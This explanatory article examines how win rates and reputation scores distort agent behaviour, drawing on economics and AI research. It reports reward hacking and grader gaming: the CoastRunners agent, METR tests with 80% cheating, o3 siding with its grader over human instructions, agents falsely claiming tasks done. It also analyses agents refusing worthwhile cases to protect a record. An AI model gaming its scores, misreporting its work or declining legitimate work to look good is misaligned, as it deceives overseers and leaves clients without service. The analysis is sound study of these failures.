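# How Track Records and Reputation Scores Shape and Distort the Behaviour of AI Agents

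## What a record is and how it acts on an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that works through a task over many steps. It combines a language model, which takes in text and produces text, with software that lets the model run other programs, search files, send messages and see the result of each step. Companies use agents to write code, handle customer requests, gather research and operate web browsers. The people who train, buy or deploy an agent seldom watch it work and instead judge it by results such as tests passed, tasks completed, cases won and customer ratings.

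Research in both economics and computer science bears on how this affects an agent's behaviour. Economists have long studied how people such as sellers and managers act when their income depends on what others infer from their past results. Computer scientists came to the question through programs that reached high scores by methods nobody had wanted. The economic theory assumes that people know about the record and care about it, but a program can game a score without knowing that the score exists. This difference causes much of the difficulty in applying findings about people to AI agents.

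### Records, scores and graders

A record is a stored history of an agent's results, such as wins and losses, that others use to judge it. A reputation score is a number, or just a belief, about the agent's quality that somebody derives from the record. Different calculations can give very different but equally honest summaries of the same record. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts. A customer who needs three successes in a row will get them only about 42% of the time, since $0.75^3 \approx 0.42$.

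Nobody can measure good legal work or helpful conversation directly, so a score has to rely on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero's (2026) review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists some common proxies: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and unit tests (short automatic checks on a piece of code) for code that works.

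The grader is the test, program, model or person that assigns the score. Programs are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they can fail a correct answer that comes in an unexpected form. Models handle open-ended work better, though their verdicts vary from run to run and need calibration against people. Human experts are the standard against which programs and models are judged, but they are slow and expensive. A grader that reads only an agent's final message will pass an agent that says it booked a flight, even if the database contains no reservation. Graders can also fail good work. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Opus 4.5 received a failing grade after finding a loophole in the booking policy that gave the customer a better solution.

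In machine learning, a reward is the grader's verdict expressed as a number. The training algorithm uses this number to calculate how to adjust the model, which isn't given anything as it would be with a reward in the ordinary sense.

Suppose a legal AI agent has a public win record, and a client brings it ten cases. Each case is worth 100 to the client if it succeeds and costs 25 to run whatever the result. The cases differ in their chance of success, $p$. The client gains on average whenever $100p - 25 > 0$, so any case with better than a one-in-four chance is worth bringing. The list of past wins and losses is the record, the court is the grader, and the reputation score is the agent's win rate, which is its wins divided by the cases that count in the record. The client wants money left over after costs. The win rate is a reasonable proxy for that, since an agent that argues well will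 win more often.

### Why people keep records

*Reputation Systems* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2000) describes the problem that records solve, using the online auctions of the day. People who deal with each other repeatedly learn what the other is like, and each has a reason to behave well because the other can repay good or bad treatment next time. (The political scientist Robert Axelrod called this prospect the "shadow of the future".) Strangers on the internet have no shared history and don't expect to deal with each other again. A public record partly makes up for both, because the buyer can see how the seller treated others, and the seller knows that later buyers will see how this sale went.

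Without a readable record, buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad, so they offer everyone a cautious price. Good sellers refuse it and leave, until only the worst remain. This is the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". With a record, the bad sellers get the low prices instead. Resnick and colleagues cited eBay auctions of coins and computer chips in which sellers with good reputations earned a premium. They also conceded that such systems should fail in theory, because buyers gain nothing by leaving a rating and sellers gain a lot by manipulating one, but in practice the systems seemed to work reasonably well.

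Records can also reward effort that nobody observes. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999) models a worker whose contract does not tie pay to results. Employers infer the worker's ability from performance and set each period's wage by the output they expect. Unseen effort still affects performance, and therefore later wages. Similarly, the legal agent's client cannot tell whether the agent read every document in the file, but careless reading will lose some cases, and those losses will show in its record.

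These arguments come from work on people. They apply to an AI agent only if its results affect its later behaviour or that of any agent that replaces it.

### Three routes from the record to behaviour

One such link is training. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers inside it that turn input into output. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Fudan University, distinguishes three common sources of the score. In the first, human raters compare pairs of answers, and a separate model learns to predict their preferences and supplies the reward. In the second, an AI judge replaces the human raters. In the third, a program checks the answer, as with unit tests and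 mathematics problems. Each of these methods loses information. For example, a checker that tests only the final answer gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with an invented derivation.

A score can shape a model's behaviour this way even if the model doesn't know it has one. Earlier in 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins unusually often. According to OpenAI's explanation, which Rogero summarises, the company had built a grader to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and the grader gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The models learned to mention them, OpenAI used the resulting answers to train further models, and the habit spread. An older medical case shows a similar effect without reinforcement learning. Researchers trained models to find pneumonia in chest scans, but the models learned to recognise scans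 from hospitals where pneumonia was common, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Training the legal agent with court victories as the reward would shape its behaviour in the same way, even if the model never saw the word "record".

Instructions and memory work differently because the record reaches the agent as text. An operator can tell the agent what its target is, or give it a file of its own past results to read before the next task. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) includes a prompt for coding agents that reads, "Your only goal is for your solution to pass the grading script successfully." The prompt also describes the task description as merely a guide. Another version describes tricks against the grader as undesirable and includes a request to solve problems normally. Such wording can change what an agent treats as its job without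 changing its weights, but it does not always work. In 2025 tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the rate of cheating was 80% both with the original prompt and after the testers added a request not to cheat, as Rogero reports.

Selection changes which agents are in use without changing any individual agent. Customers hire the ones with good records, and owners keep or copy them and retire the rest. Developers already choose models this way. Anthropic notes that a team with a good set of tests can evaluate a new model and switch to it within days, while a team without one faces weeks of checking. If the legal agent's owner runs twenty variants and keeps the three with the best win rates, any that happen to turn down difficult cases may well be among the three, regardless of why they turn them down.

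So only the instruction-and-memory route needs the agent to know about the record, in the sense that the information is in the text the model reads. Training and selection can both produce an agent that behaves as if it were guarding its record, even if nobody ever mentioned one to it. Deleting the win rate from the legal agent's instructions therefore closes only one route. The distinction also limits how far economic models apply. Resnick's sellers and Holmström's employee understand that others are watching and plan accordingly, which makes them a fair model of an agent that reads its own ratings. The same prediction may hold for an agent shaped by training or selection, but it needs a different argument.

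The routes can also overlap, since training may teach a model about its graders as well as shape its habits. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research in which the model o3 increasingly sided with the grading algorithm over human instructions as its training went on. It is harder to tell whether this amounts to wanting a good score than whether scores shape behaviour.

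### When the score rises and the work gets worse

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes the best-known early case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the course, not by progressing around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared, and it scored on average 20% higher than human players without finishing the race.

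Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave this kind of failure its first formal definition. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that fixes how likely the agent is to take each action in each situation. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with a discount on later ones, and $J(\pi)$ is the return that policy $\pi$ earns on average. There are two such averages, one computed from the proxy reward and one from the true reward. Reward hacking is a change of policy, from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, that raises expected proxy return while expected true return falls:

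$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

If the policies open to the agent include any such pair, the proxy is hackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy counts only the attic. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its proxy return rises from 0 to 1 while its true return falls from 2 to 1. A proxy that ignores only the kitchen allows no such reversal. A proxy that counts every room can still fail if the rooms differ in value. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy is the number of clean rooms. It then ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (count 2, worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone (count 1, worth 3). A tally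 of court victories has the same flaw wherever cases differ in value.

If an agent may choose among all policies, including ones that randomise, a proxy almost never avoids reversals, where one policy beats another on the proxy but loses to it on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that two reward functions are then free of reversals only if they rank all policies identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The easiest version of the proof, which covers policies that can depend on the past, starts with a policy that is best on both measures and one that is worst on both. (If no policy is best on both, the measures already disagree.) A blend follows the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise, so its value rises on both measures as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1. Any other policy has the same value as the blend at $\lambda = \alpha$ on the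 proxy and the blend at $\lambda = \beta$ on the true reward. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, the blend halfway between them beats that policy on one measure and loses to it on the other.

A hackable proxy is one that an agent could exploit, but the theorem does not establish whether training will ever find the exploit. The definition also counts harmless reversals. For example, an agent that learns to wash dishes could in principle follow a policy that solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty, but training it to wash dishes is not a realistic way to arrive at that policy. With a finite set of policies, useful proxies without reversals always exist, so restricting what an agent can do is one way to avoid the problem.

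Many writers use "reward hacking" more loosely. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines it as any effective but unintended way of obtaining reward. This includes exploiting flawed scores, as in the boat race, and exploiting bugs or gaps in the environment to skip the challenge. Under this definition, an agent can hack its reward without harming the true goal, so studies that report different rates may be using different definitions.

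Goodhart's law is the older and more general statement of the trouble. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version runs: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, takes over four mechanisms from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant:

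- In the regressional form, the proxy and the goal go together only imperfectly, so that a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone will miss better ones.
- In the extremal form, hard optimisation pushes into a range where the two no longer go together at all, often with little warning.
- In the causal form, somebody raises the proxy without touching whatever linked it to the goal.
- In the adversarial form, another party exploits the proxy for its own ends.

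In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which optimising a measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. If very large gaps are not too rare, optimising the measure can harm the goal. Reward hacking in the formal sense falls under the strong law, since it requires the true return to decrease. Early evidence can mislead because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a high proxy score tends to go with real quality at the start of training. The two diverge later, once optimisation has pushed the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the process of building the grader.

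### Where the win record can bend the legal agent's choices

People with records to protect supplied examples long before AI agents did. Skalse and colleagues cite universities that turned away their most qualified applicants in order to look selective and lift their ratings. That distortion entered at admission, before any teaching took place. For the legal agent with its ten cases there are four points at which the win record can enter:

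1. Taking the case: the agent accepts or declines each of the ten.
2. Conducting it: the agent decides how much work to do, which arguments to risk and which methods to use.
3. Settling it: the agent advises the client to accept an offer, to go on to judgment or to drop the claim.
4. Reporting on it: the agent tells the client, and whoever keeps the record, what happened and what went wrong.

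## Choosing cases to protect a win rate

An agent can improve its record before doing any work by being careful about which cases it accepts. Suppose the legal agent has won $W$ of its $N$ past cases and is considering a new one, which it would win with probability $p$. If it takes the case, its expected win rate becomes $(W+p)/(N+1)$. The change from the old rate is

$$\frac{W+p}{N+1}-\frac{W}{N}=\frac{p-W/N}{N+1}.$$

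This is positive only if $p$ exceeds $W/N$, so a new case raises the expected rate only if the agent's chance of winning it is better than its win rate so far. After 80 wins in 100 cases, taking a case with a 60% chance lowers the expected rate to $80.6/101$, or 79.8%. The formula does not include the value of the case to the client, so the result is the same even if the client may be about to lose a house.

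An agent with a better record has reason to refuse more cases. To protect a 95% win rate, it should turn down a case that it would win nine times in ten, and with a perfect record it cannot raise its rate at all. Each case also changes a short record more than a long one, because the change is divided by $N+1$. Taking a case with a 60% chance of winning lowers the expected win rate by about 1.8 percentage points for an agent with 8 wins in 10, but by only about 0.02 points for an agent with 800 wins in 1,000. The pressure to refuse is therefore strongest on a new agent that has started well.

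The rule can also make an agent take cases it should decline. With the earlier figures of 100 for a win and 25 to run the case, a case with a 20% chance of success loses the client 5 on average. An agent with 10 wins in 100 still raises its expected win rate by taking it. An agent with a good record can pad it with trivial claims. A claim worth 20, with the same running cost and a 99% chance of success, also loses the client about 5 on average, but it raises almost any agent's expected win rate.

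### The ten cases

Suppose the agent is offered ten cases with win probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Only the last falls below the client's break-even point of 0.25, so the agent should take the first nine. The table shows the results if the agent takes cases in order, starting with the strongest, and stops at different points.

| Cases taken | Expected wins | Expected win rate | Net value to client |
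|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 95% | 70 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 90% | 195 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 80% | 330 |
| 9 | 6.0 | 67% | 375 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 62% | 370 |

An agent that has to hold a 90% win rate stops after three cases, and the client gets 195 instead of 375. The other six cases would each have made money on average, from 55 for the 80% case down to 5 for the 30% case, for a total of 180. An agent that already had 80 wins in 100 and wanted the highest possible rate would accept the same three cases, because the fourth, at 80%, would very slightly lower the rate that the first three had raised.

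These differences don't reflect skill, because the agent's chance of winning each case is the same whichever other cases it takes. But a new client comparing an agent that wins 90% of its cases with one that wins 67% would probably hire the first, even though it leaves almost half of the available money uncollected.

Scoring the agent on its number of wins instead of its win rate removes its reason to refuse good cases, but gives it a reason to accept bad ones, because any case with some chance of success adds to the expected total. The agent therefore takes the tenth case, which raises expected wins from 6.0 to 6.2 and costs the client 5. The loss is small only because the list contains a single bad case. If the agent could also bring a hundred cases with a 5% chance of success each, it would expect five more wins and lose the client another 2,000.

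An agent can raise its expected win rate by refusing cases only if it can tell strong cases from weak ones before it accepts them.

### Settled cases

Many disputes end before judgment, and whoever keeps the record has to decide how to count them. Taking the 60% case to trial is worth $0.6 \times 100 - 25 = 35$ to the client, so if the opponent offers 20 before anyone has spent money on the case, the client should refuse. But if settled cases do not count, an agent with 80 wins in 100 cases keeps its 80% win rate by settling and expects it to fall to 79.8% by going to trial. The agent may therefore advise the client to accept the offer.

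Counting settlements as wins or losses causes other mistakes. If a settlement counts as a win, accepting even an offer of 1 raises the agent's rate to $81/101$, or 80.2%. If it counts as a loss, the agent has a reason to reject a generous offer of 50, because its rate would be 79.2% after settling and an expected 79.8% after a trial.

Settlement also makes court statistics hard to interpret. In *Convictions versus Conviction Rates*, Rasmusen, Raghav and Ramseyer (2008) recall George Priest and Benjamin Klein's 1984 argument about civil cases. Plaintiffs might win 90% of the cases that reach a verdict even if most plaintiffs have weak claims, because those with weak claims expect to lose and settle for small sums. The win rate at trial covers only the disputes in which the two sides disagreed about the likely outcome.

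### Prosecutors and their conviction rates

Prosecutors are a close human counterpart to the legal agent, since they choose their cases and, in most of the United States, run for election on the results. Rasmusen and colleagues quote a newspaper report on a candidate for county prosecutor who claimed a personal conviction rate of 98%. They point out that a prosecutor who spent a whole year on one case could easily reach 100%. They suggest that voters pay attention to the rate because they can learn little from the number of convictions without knowing how many cases the prosecutor could have brought.

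In their model, each possible case has a strength $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Prosecuting it costs a fixed amount $C$ plus whatever effort $e$ the prosecutor spends on it, and the chance of conviction is $\theta P(e)$, where $P$ rises with effort but by less and less. The prosecutor has a limited budget and makes two decisions: a cutoff $\underline{\theta}$, above which the office prosecutes every case, and the effort to spend on each. If $f(\theta)$ describes how common cases of each strength are, and $F(\underline{\theta})$ is the share that fall below the cutoff, the conviction rate is

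$$\frac{1}{1-F(\underline{\theta})}\int_{\underline{\theta}}^{1} f(\theta)\,\theta P(e(\theta))\,d\theta.$$

The integral is the number of convictions, and $1-F(\underline{\theta})$ is the share of cases prosecuted. Lowering the cutoff increases both.

The first version of the model has a prosecutor who cares only about the public good, measured by the total value of the penalties the office can expect to win. This prosecutor spends more on each accepted case until another dollar there brings only as much benefit as the average dollar spent on the weakest accepted case. A bigger budget then leads to more cases and more effort on each. The extra effort raises the conviction rate, but the added cases are weaker and lower it, so the rate could rise or fall overall. A high conviction rate therefore isn't reliable evidence of good work, even when the prosecutor has no wish to look good. In the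 model, more sceptical juries can also raise the rate if they make prosecutors drop enough weak cases.

In the second version, the prosecutor also values the conviction rate for its own sake, along with personal goals such as an easier job or a later career. A bigger budget then may not produce more prosecutions, because the prosecutor might take fewer cases and spend more on winning each one. Rasmusen and colleagues compare this to a shopper who buys less margarine after a pay rise.

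They tested the two versions using a 2001 survey of state prosecutors' offices and FBI crime figures. After they removed the largest districts and some with impossible conviction rates, 1,625 districts remained. The median conviction rate, counting both guilty pleas and trials, was 90%. With other factors held constant, a 10% larger budget was associated with a conviction rate about 1.1% higher and roughly 2.5% more prosecutions. The public-spirited version predicts the increase in prosecutions, but the other version is also consistent with it.

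Taking more cases hardly lowered the conviction rate. With the budget fixed, a 10% increase in prosecutions was associated with a conviction rate only 0.31% lower, which would take a 90% rate to about 89.7%. This implies that about 87% of the additional cases ended in conviction. The average American prosecutor apparently had plenty of strong cases left to bring, so refusing some would have raised the conviction rate very little. The legal agent's rate is much more sensitive to added cases, falling from 90% to 67% when it goes from three cases to nine.

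The evidence that prosecutors were protecting their rates is weaker. The second version of the model predicts higher rates among elected prosecutors, who have voters to impress, than among appointed ones. Rasmusen and colleagues found this in their preferred analysis, but two alternative analyses gave statistically insignificant results in opposite directions. The model also predicts lower rates where terms of office are longer and elections less frequent. They instead found higher rates there, a marginally significant result they could not explain. They described the overall support for the second version as mild. Their data were office-wide totals and did not include the strength of the cases prosecutors declined, so they could not observe case selection directly.

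Other evidence in the same work suggests that a high win rate may have nothing to do with reputation. Japanese prosecutors won 99.9% of their cases, but they prosecuted only about 14% of the people arrested, compared with roughly 42% in the United States. Each Japanese prosecutor also had more than twice as many crimes to handle as an American one. The comparison is crude, as Rasmusen and colleagues acknowledge, but an overworked office would bring only its strongest cases whether or not anyone cared about its record. They also cite Richard Boylan's 2005 study of United States Attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors, which found that conviction rates made no difference to whether they later became judges, while the total prison time they obtained did. A prosecutor hoping to become a judge would therefore have no career reason to protect a conviction rate.

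An experiment by Ralston, Aimone and colleagues (2023), *Prosecutor plea bargaining and conviction rate structure*, comes closer to the settlement example. Sixty people, mostly undergraduates, played prosecutors in small groups, and the two with the highest conviction rates in each group won cash bonuses. The players handled accusations of small, medium and large thefts, with weak, medium or strong evidence. For each accusation, they could drop the charge, go straight to trial or offer a plea bargain, which is a lighter charge in return for a guilty plea. Accepted pleas counted towards the conviction rate in about half of the sessions, and only trials counted in the others.

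Counting pleas in the record led the human players to take fewer cases straight to trial (32.5%, compared with 50.7% when pleas did not count) and to offer more pleas (in 49.6% of cases, compared with 32.6%). It also led them to threaten defendants who refused a plea with a larger increase in the charge.

Whether pleas counted towards the conviction rate did not significantly change how many cases players dropped, although the researchers had thought players might discard more weak cases when pleas did not count. This is some evidence against the simplest explanation of case selection, but it wasn't a full test. Both groups were competing on conviction rates, so the comparison cannot show how many cases they would have dropped if nobody had been keeping score.

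### Surgeons and their report cards

Stronger evidence of selection comes from heart surgery. In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for bypass operations, which route blood around blocked arteries. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both hospital and surgeon figures that November. People called these tables report cards. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, a form of difficulty adjustment.

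Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared changes in these two states with changes in the rest of the country between 1987 and 1994. They used records of elderly patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme, and measured how ill each patient was by their hospital care in the previous year. They followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, as well as those who had a bypass. This mattered because surgeons can decline to operate on a patient but have almost no influence over who arrives at a hospital with a heart attack.

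After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became about 4 to 5% healthier on the researchers' measures, relative to those elsewhere, but heart attack patients did not. Heart attack patients became 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points more likely to have a bypass within a year, from a base of 13.1%, and the whole increase was among healthier patients. Sicker patients also became less likely to receive angioplasty, a less invasive way of opening an artery.

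Among sicker patients, the rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks became more common. One version of the analysis also found more deaths in this group, but another did not. Healthier patients did slightly better, with a small fall in heart failure. Hospital spending rose for both groups, but the increase was not statistically significant when the researchers compared the two states only with their neighbours.

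The report cards may also have helped to match difficult cases with good hospitals. Sicker heart attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, and Dranove and colleagues used teaching status as a rough sign of quality. They concluded that the harm outweighed this benefit, at least in the short run.

Their conclusion conflicted with earlier studies of New York, which had found large improvements in the quality of care. Those studies looked only at patients who had surgery. When Dranove and colleagues did the same with their own data, they also found that the death rate within a year of the operation had fallen, by about one percentage point. They attributed the fall to the choice of patients.

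An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a surgeon sees 80 patients who each have a 2% risk of dying after surgery and 20 sicker patients whose risk is 15%. Operating on everyone leads to 4.6 expected deaths, a death rate of 4.6%. If the surgeon refuses the sicker patients, the published rate falls to 2%. But if a quarter of those refused die without the operation, expected deaths among all 100 patients rise to 6.6.

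Surveys of doctors had mixed results. In one, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. Other surveys found little effect on decisions. Dranove and colleagues also allowed that the long-run effects might be positive and large, since their data covered at most the first four years. In that time most surgeons would have stayed in practice, and hospitals would have had little chance to improve or to lose patients to better hospitals.

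Adjusting scores for illness did not stop surgeons from selecting patients, likely in part because surgeons know more about a patient than any database contains. Two patients may both be recorded as diabetic when one has a much more serious case, and a surgeon who turns that patient away improves both the raw and the adjusted score. A legal agent that has read the whole file could have the same advantage over whoever rates the difficulty of its cases.

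### Refusing too much and guessing too much

Surgeons and prosecutors know that their results are being counted, but selecting agents by win rate can favour those that refuse cases even if the agents know nothing of the record. With the ten cases above, an owner who chose by win rate would keep a variant that takes three cases over an equally skilled one that takes nine, and each client would be 180 worse off. This result comes from arithmetic, not an experiment, and holds only if declined cases stay out of the record.

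If a declined case counts as a loss, the effect reverses. The legal agent's win rate is now its wins divided by all ten cases on offer, so it gets the highest rate by taking all of them, including the one that loses money. A win rate therefore encourages an agent to refuse too many cases if declined cases are left out, and to attempt too many if they count as failures.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) applies this second point to the confident false statements that language models often make. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has a 10% chance of being correct, guessing earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Guessing therefore never scores worse on average. A developer who trains or chooses models by such scores will tend to get models that guess.

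Their remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. The test sets a confidence level $t$, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, while "I don't know" still scores zero. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

from answering. This is above zero only when $p>t$. If $t$ is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects $0.8-0.2\times3=0.2$ points and should answer, while one that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6 points and should abstain.

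The same formula fits the legal agent. A win leaves the client 75 better off after costs and a loss leaves the client 25 worse off, so a loss is one third the size of a gain. The client breaks even when the chance of winning is 0.25, and $t/(1-t)$ is also one third when $t$ is 0.25. A record that gave 1 point for a win, deducted one third of a point for a loss and gave nothing for a declined case would make the agent take exactly the nine cases worth taking. Its expected score would be $6-3/3=5$, which at 75 per point equals the client's expected gain of 375.

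A single penalty works here because every case has the same value and cost. If these differed between cases, each case would need its own penalty. The agent also has to estimate its chances fairly accurately, because an agent that mistakes a 20% chance of winning for a 40% chance will still take the case.

### When selection spoils an AI record

Leaving out results after seeing them can inflate a track record more than choosing cases beforehand, because it doesn't require guessing which cases will go well. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes AI developers who tested many variants of a model in private and published only the best result. Suppose a developer has ten equally good variants, each with a true score of 70, and luck typically moves a measured score up or down by about 2 points. The best of the ten will score about 73 on average, while a competitor's equally good model, submitted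 once, will score about 70.

Testing all the variants and releasing the best is sensible if they differ in quality. The published score will still tend to be too high, because the winner is likely to have been lucky as well as good. People cannot tell how much of the score is luck unless they know how many variants were tested.

Selection can also make an AI system's record look worse. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) studied lawsuits that people filed in United States federal courts without a lawyer. These made up 11.3% of civil filings before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 16.9% afterwards. To look for AI's influence, he examined 12,842 of the complaints, the documents that begin a lawsuit, in two categories where the increase was especially large. He flagged complaints that had enough of three features common in AI-written text: sentences of similar length, certain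 characteristic words and a varied vocabulary.

Among complaints that did not use a standard court form, the flagged ones looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words against 4.4 for the others. But judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases that had ended, compared with 53.6% of the rest. Flagged cases also had a lower win rate, 6.4% against 8.4%, though this difference was not statistically significant. It was based on only 47 judgments in flagged cases, about three of them wins, and 333 in the others.

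One explanation is that AI adds citations without improving the argument. Another is that AI makes it easier to file a lawsuit, so people bring weak cases that they would previously have given up on. Cohen-Sasson also suggests that chatbots may encourage people by agreeing that they have been wronged. His data cannot separate these explanations or show who actually used AI, since the flag depends only on the text. Many recent cases were also still open.

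If the second explanation is right, the higher dismissal rate is weak evidence of how well AI drafts a complaint. More people could even win while the dismissal rate rises. If easier drafting raised the number of lawsuits from 100 to 150 and the win rate fell from 8% to 6%, the number of successful plaintiffs would rise from eight to nine.

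## Avoiding risks that could end in visible failure

An agent that has accepted a legal case must then decide how to conduct it. An unusual argument might win a case that a conventional one would lose, but it might also fail, and everyone who follows the agent's record would see the failure. Economists study such choices as examples of career concerns, the incentives people have because others judge their ability by their present results.

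The standard model is the one by Holmström, whose employee works hard without a bonus because employers infer ability from performance. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, goes through the inference. The result in period $t$ is $y_t=\theta+a_t+\varepsilon_t$, where $\theta$ is ability, $a_t$ is effort and $\varepsilon_t$ is luck. Employers cannot see the effort, but they can work out how much the employee will choose to make, and they subtract that amount from the result to get $z_t$. Their new estimate of ability is a weighted average of the old estimate $\mu_t$ and this adjusted result:

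$$\mu_{t+1}=\frac{\tau_t\mu_t+\tau_\varepsilon z_t}{\tau_t+\tau_\varepsilon}.$$

The weight $\tau_t$ measures how sure employers already are, and $\tau_\varepsilon$ measures how much they can learn from one result, which is less when luck plays a large part. If the old estimate is 50 and has three times the weight of a single result, an adjusted result of 70 moves the estimate to $(3\times50+70)/4=55$. An extra unit of effort would have raised the estimate by another quarter of a unit and increased the employee's later wages. Employers expect this effort and allow for it, so an employee who stopped making it would look less able.

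Each result counts for less as the record grows, so the incentive fades over time unless ability keeps changing. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some mathematical errors in Holmström's paper and clarified its assumptions, but the results stayed qualitatively the same.

In this model the employee can influence the estimate only by working harder, which is good for the employer. Holmström also argued that career motives can do harm, because what raises a person's market value may have little to do with what makes money for the firm. The two can conflict, for example, when the employee chooses between a risky and a safe course of action.

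### When a risk is bad for reputation

Take an agent that is either good, succeeding 80% of the time, or poor, succeeding 50% of the time. Observers think the two are equally likely. If the agent tries something risky and succeeds, the probability that it is good becomes

$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.5}=\frac{0.40}{0.65}\approx0.62.$$

After a failure it becomes $0.10/0.35$, or about 0.29. A safe action that reveals nothing leaves it at 0.50.

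Failure lowers the belief more than success raises it, but success is more likely. The agent succeeds 65% of the time on average, so the average belief after the risky action is $0.65\times0.615+0.35\times0.286=0.50$, which is where it started. The average always stays the same when observers update correctly and the agent knows no more than they do. An agent that only wanted the highest average reputation would therefore have no reason to avoid the risk, so its caution must have another cause.

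A reputation cutoff is enough to discourage an agent from taking risks. If the owner retires any agent whose reputation falls below 0.30, this agent will be retired after a single failure. The risky action then carries a 35% chance of retirement and the safe action carries none. An agent that has already succeeded once would survive a failure, which would lower its reputation only from 0.62 to 0.39. A cutoff therefore puts less pressure on an agent with a better record, whereas the win rate puts more. A cutoff can also encourage gambling. If clients hire only agents above 0.60, this agent is certain to get no work if it takes the safe action but has a 65% chance of work if it takes the risky one.

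A payoff that flattens as reputation rises has a similar effect. If the agent can handle at most 100 cases a month and already has that many at a reputation of 0.50, a better reputation brings it no more work, but a reputation of 0.29 cuts its caseload to about 57. The risky action leaves it with an average of $0.65\times100+0.35\times57$, or 85 cases, compared with 100 for the safe one.

An agent's private doubts also affect what it expects to happen to its reputation. If it has noticed a weakness in this particular case and puts its chance of success at 55%, while observers still judge it as if the chance were 65%, it expects its reputation to fall to $0.55\times0.615+0.45\times0.286\approx0.47$. An agent with private reasons for confidence would expect its reputation to rise.

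The safe action protects the agent's reputation only because observers don't find out what the agent missed. Suppose the 80% and 50% are the rates at which good and poor agents judge correctly whether a case is worth pursuing. If observers later learned how each rejected case would have turned out, a wrong refusal would cut the agent's reputation to 0.29, just as a failed attempt would, so refusing would no longer be a way to avoid the cutoff. In practice, a lost case produces a judgment with the agent's name on it, but there is usually no record of a good case that the agent talked its client out of.

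*Managerial Conservatism, Project Choice, and Debt* (Hirshleifer and Thakor, 1992) showed that managers who are building reputations favour relatively safe projects. Their caution can be useful when a firm is in debt, because it counteracts shareholders' potential temptation to take excessive risks at the lenders' expense.

Fear of a visible failure can also make an agent work harder. Wolitzky describes a 2013 model by Simon Board and Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn in which a firm invests in quality that its customers cannot see directly. If customers learn about quality only from breakdowns, firms with good reputations keep investing because they have the most to lose, while those with poor reputations stop. If customers learn only from breakthroughs, firms with good reputations invest less because another success would add little to their reputation.

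### Why advisers hold back good projects

*Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) combines an adviser's private doubts with missed opportunities that nobody sees. It begins, "A failed recommendation is visible; an unproposed project is not." The adviser privately judges a project's chance of success, then either recommends it or advises playing safe. The organisation has committed to following the advice. The adviser has a small personal stake in the result, aligned with the organisation's interests, and also wants observers to think well of the adviser's ability. Nobody, including the adviser, knows that ability at the start.

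In the paper's numerical example, a successful project earns 10 and a failed one loses 10, so the organisation wants every project with a better than even chance of success. Advisers' confidence that a project will succeed is spread evenly between 25% and 75%. If they recommended every project above 50%, an average of 62.5% of those projects would succeed. By the paper's formulas, observers would then raise their belief in an adviser's ability from 0.50 to 0.56 after a success and lower it to 0.40 after a failure.

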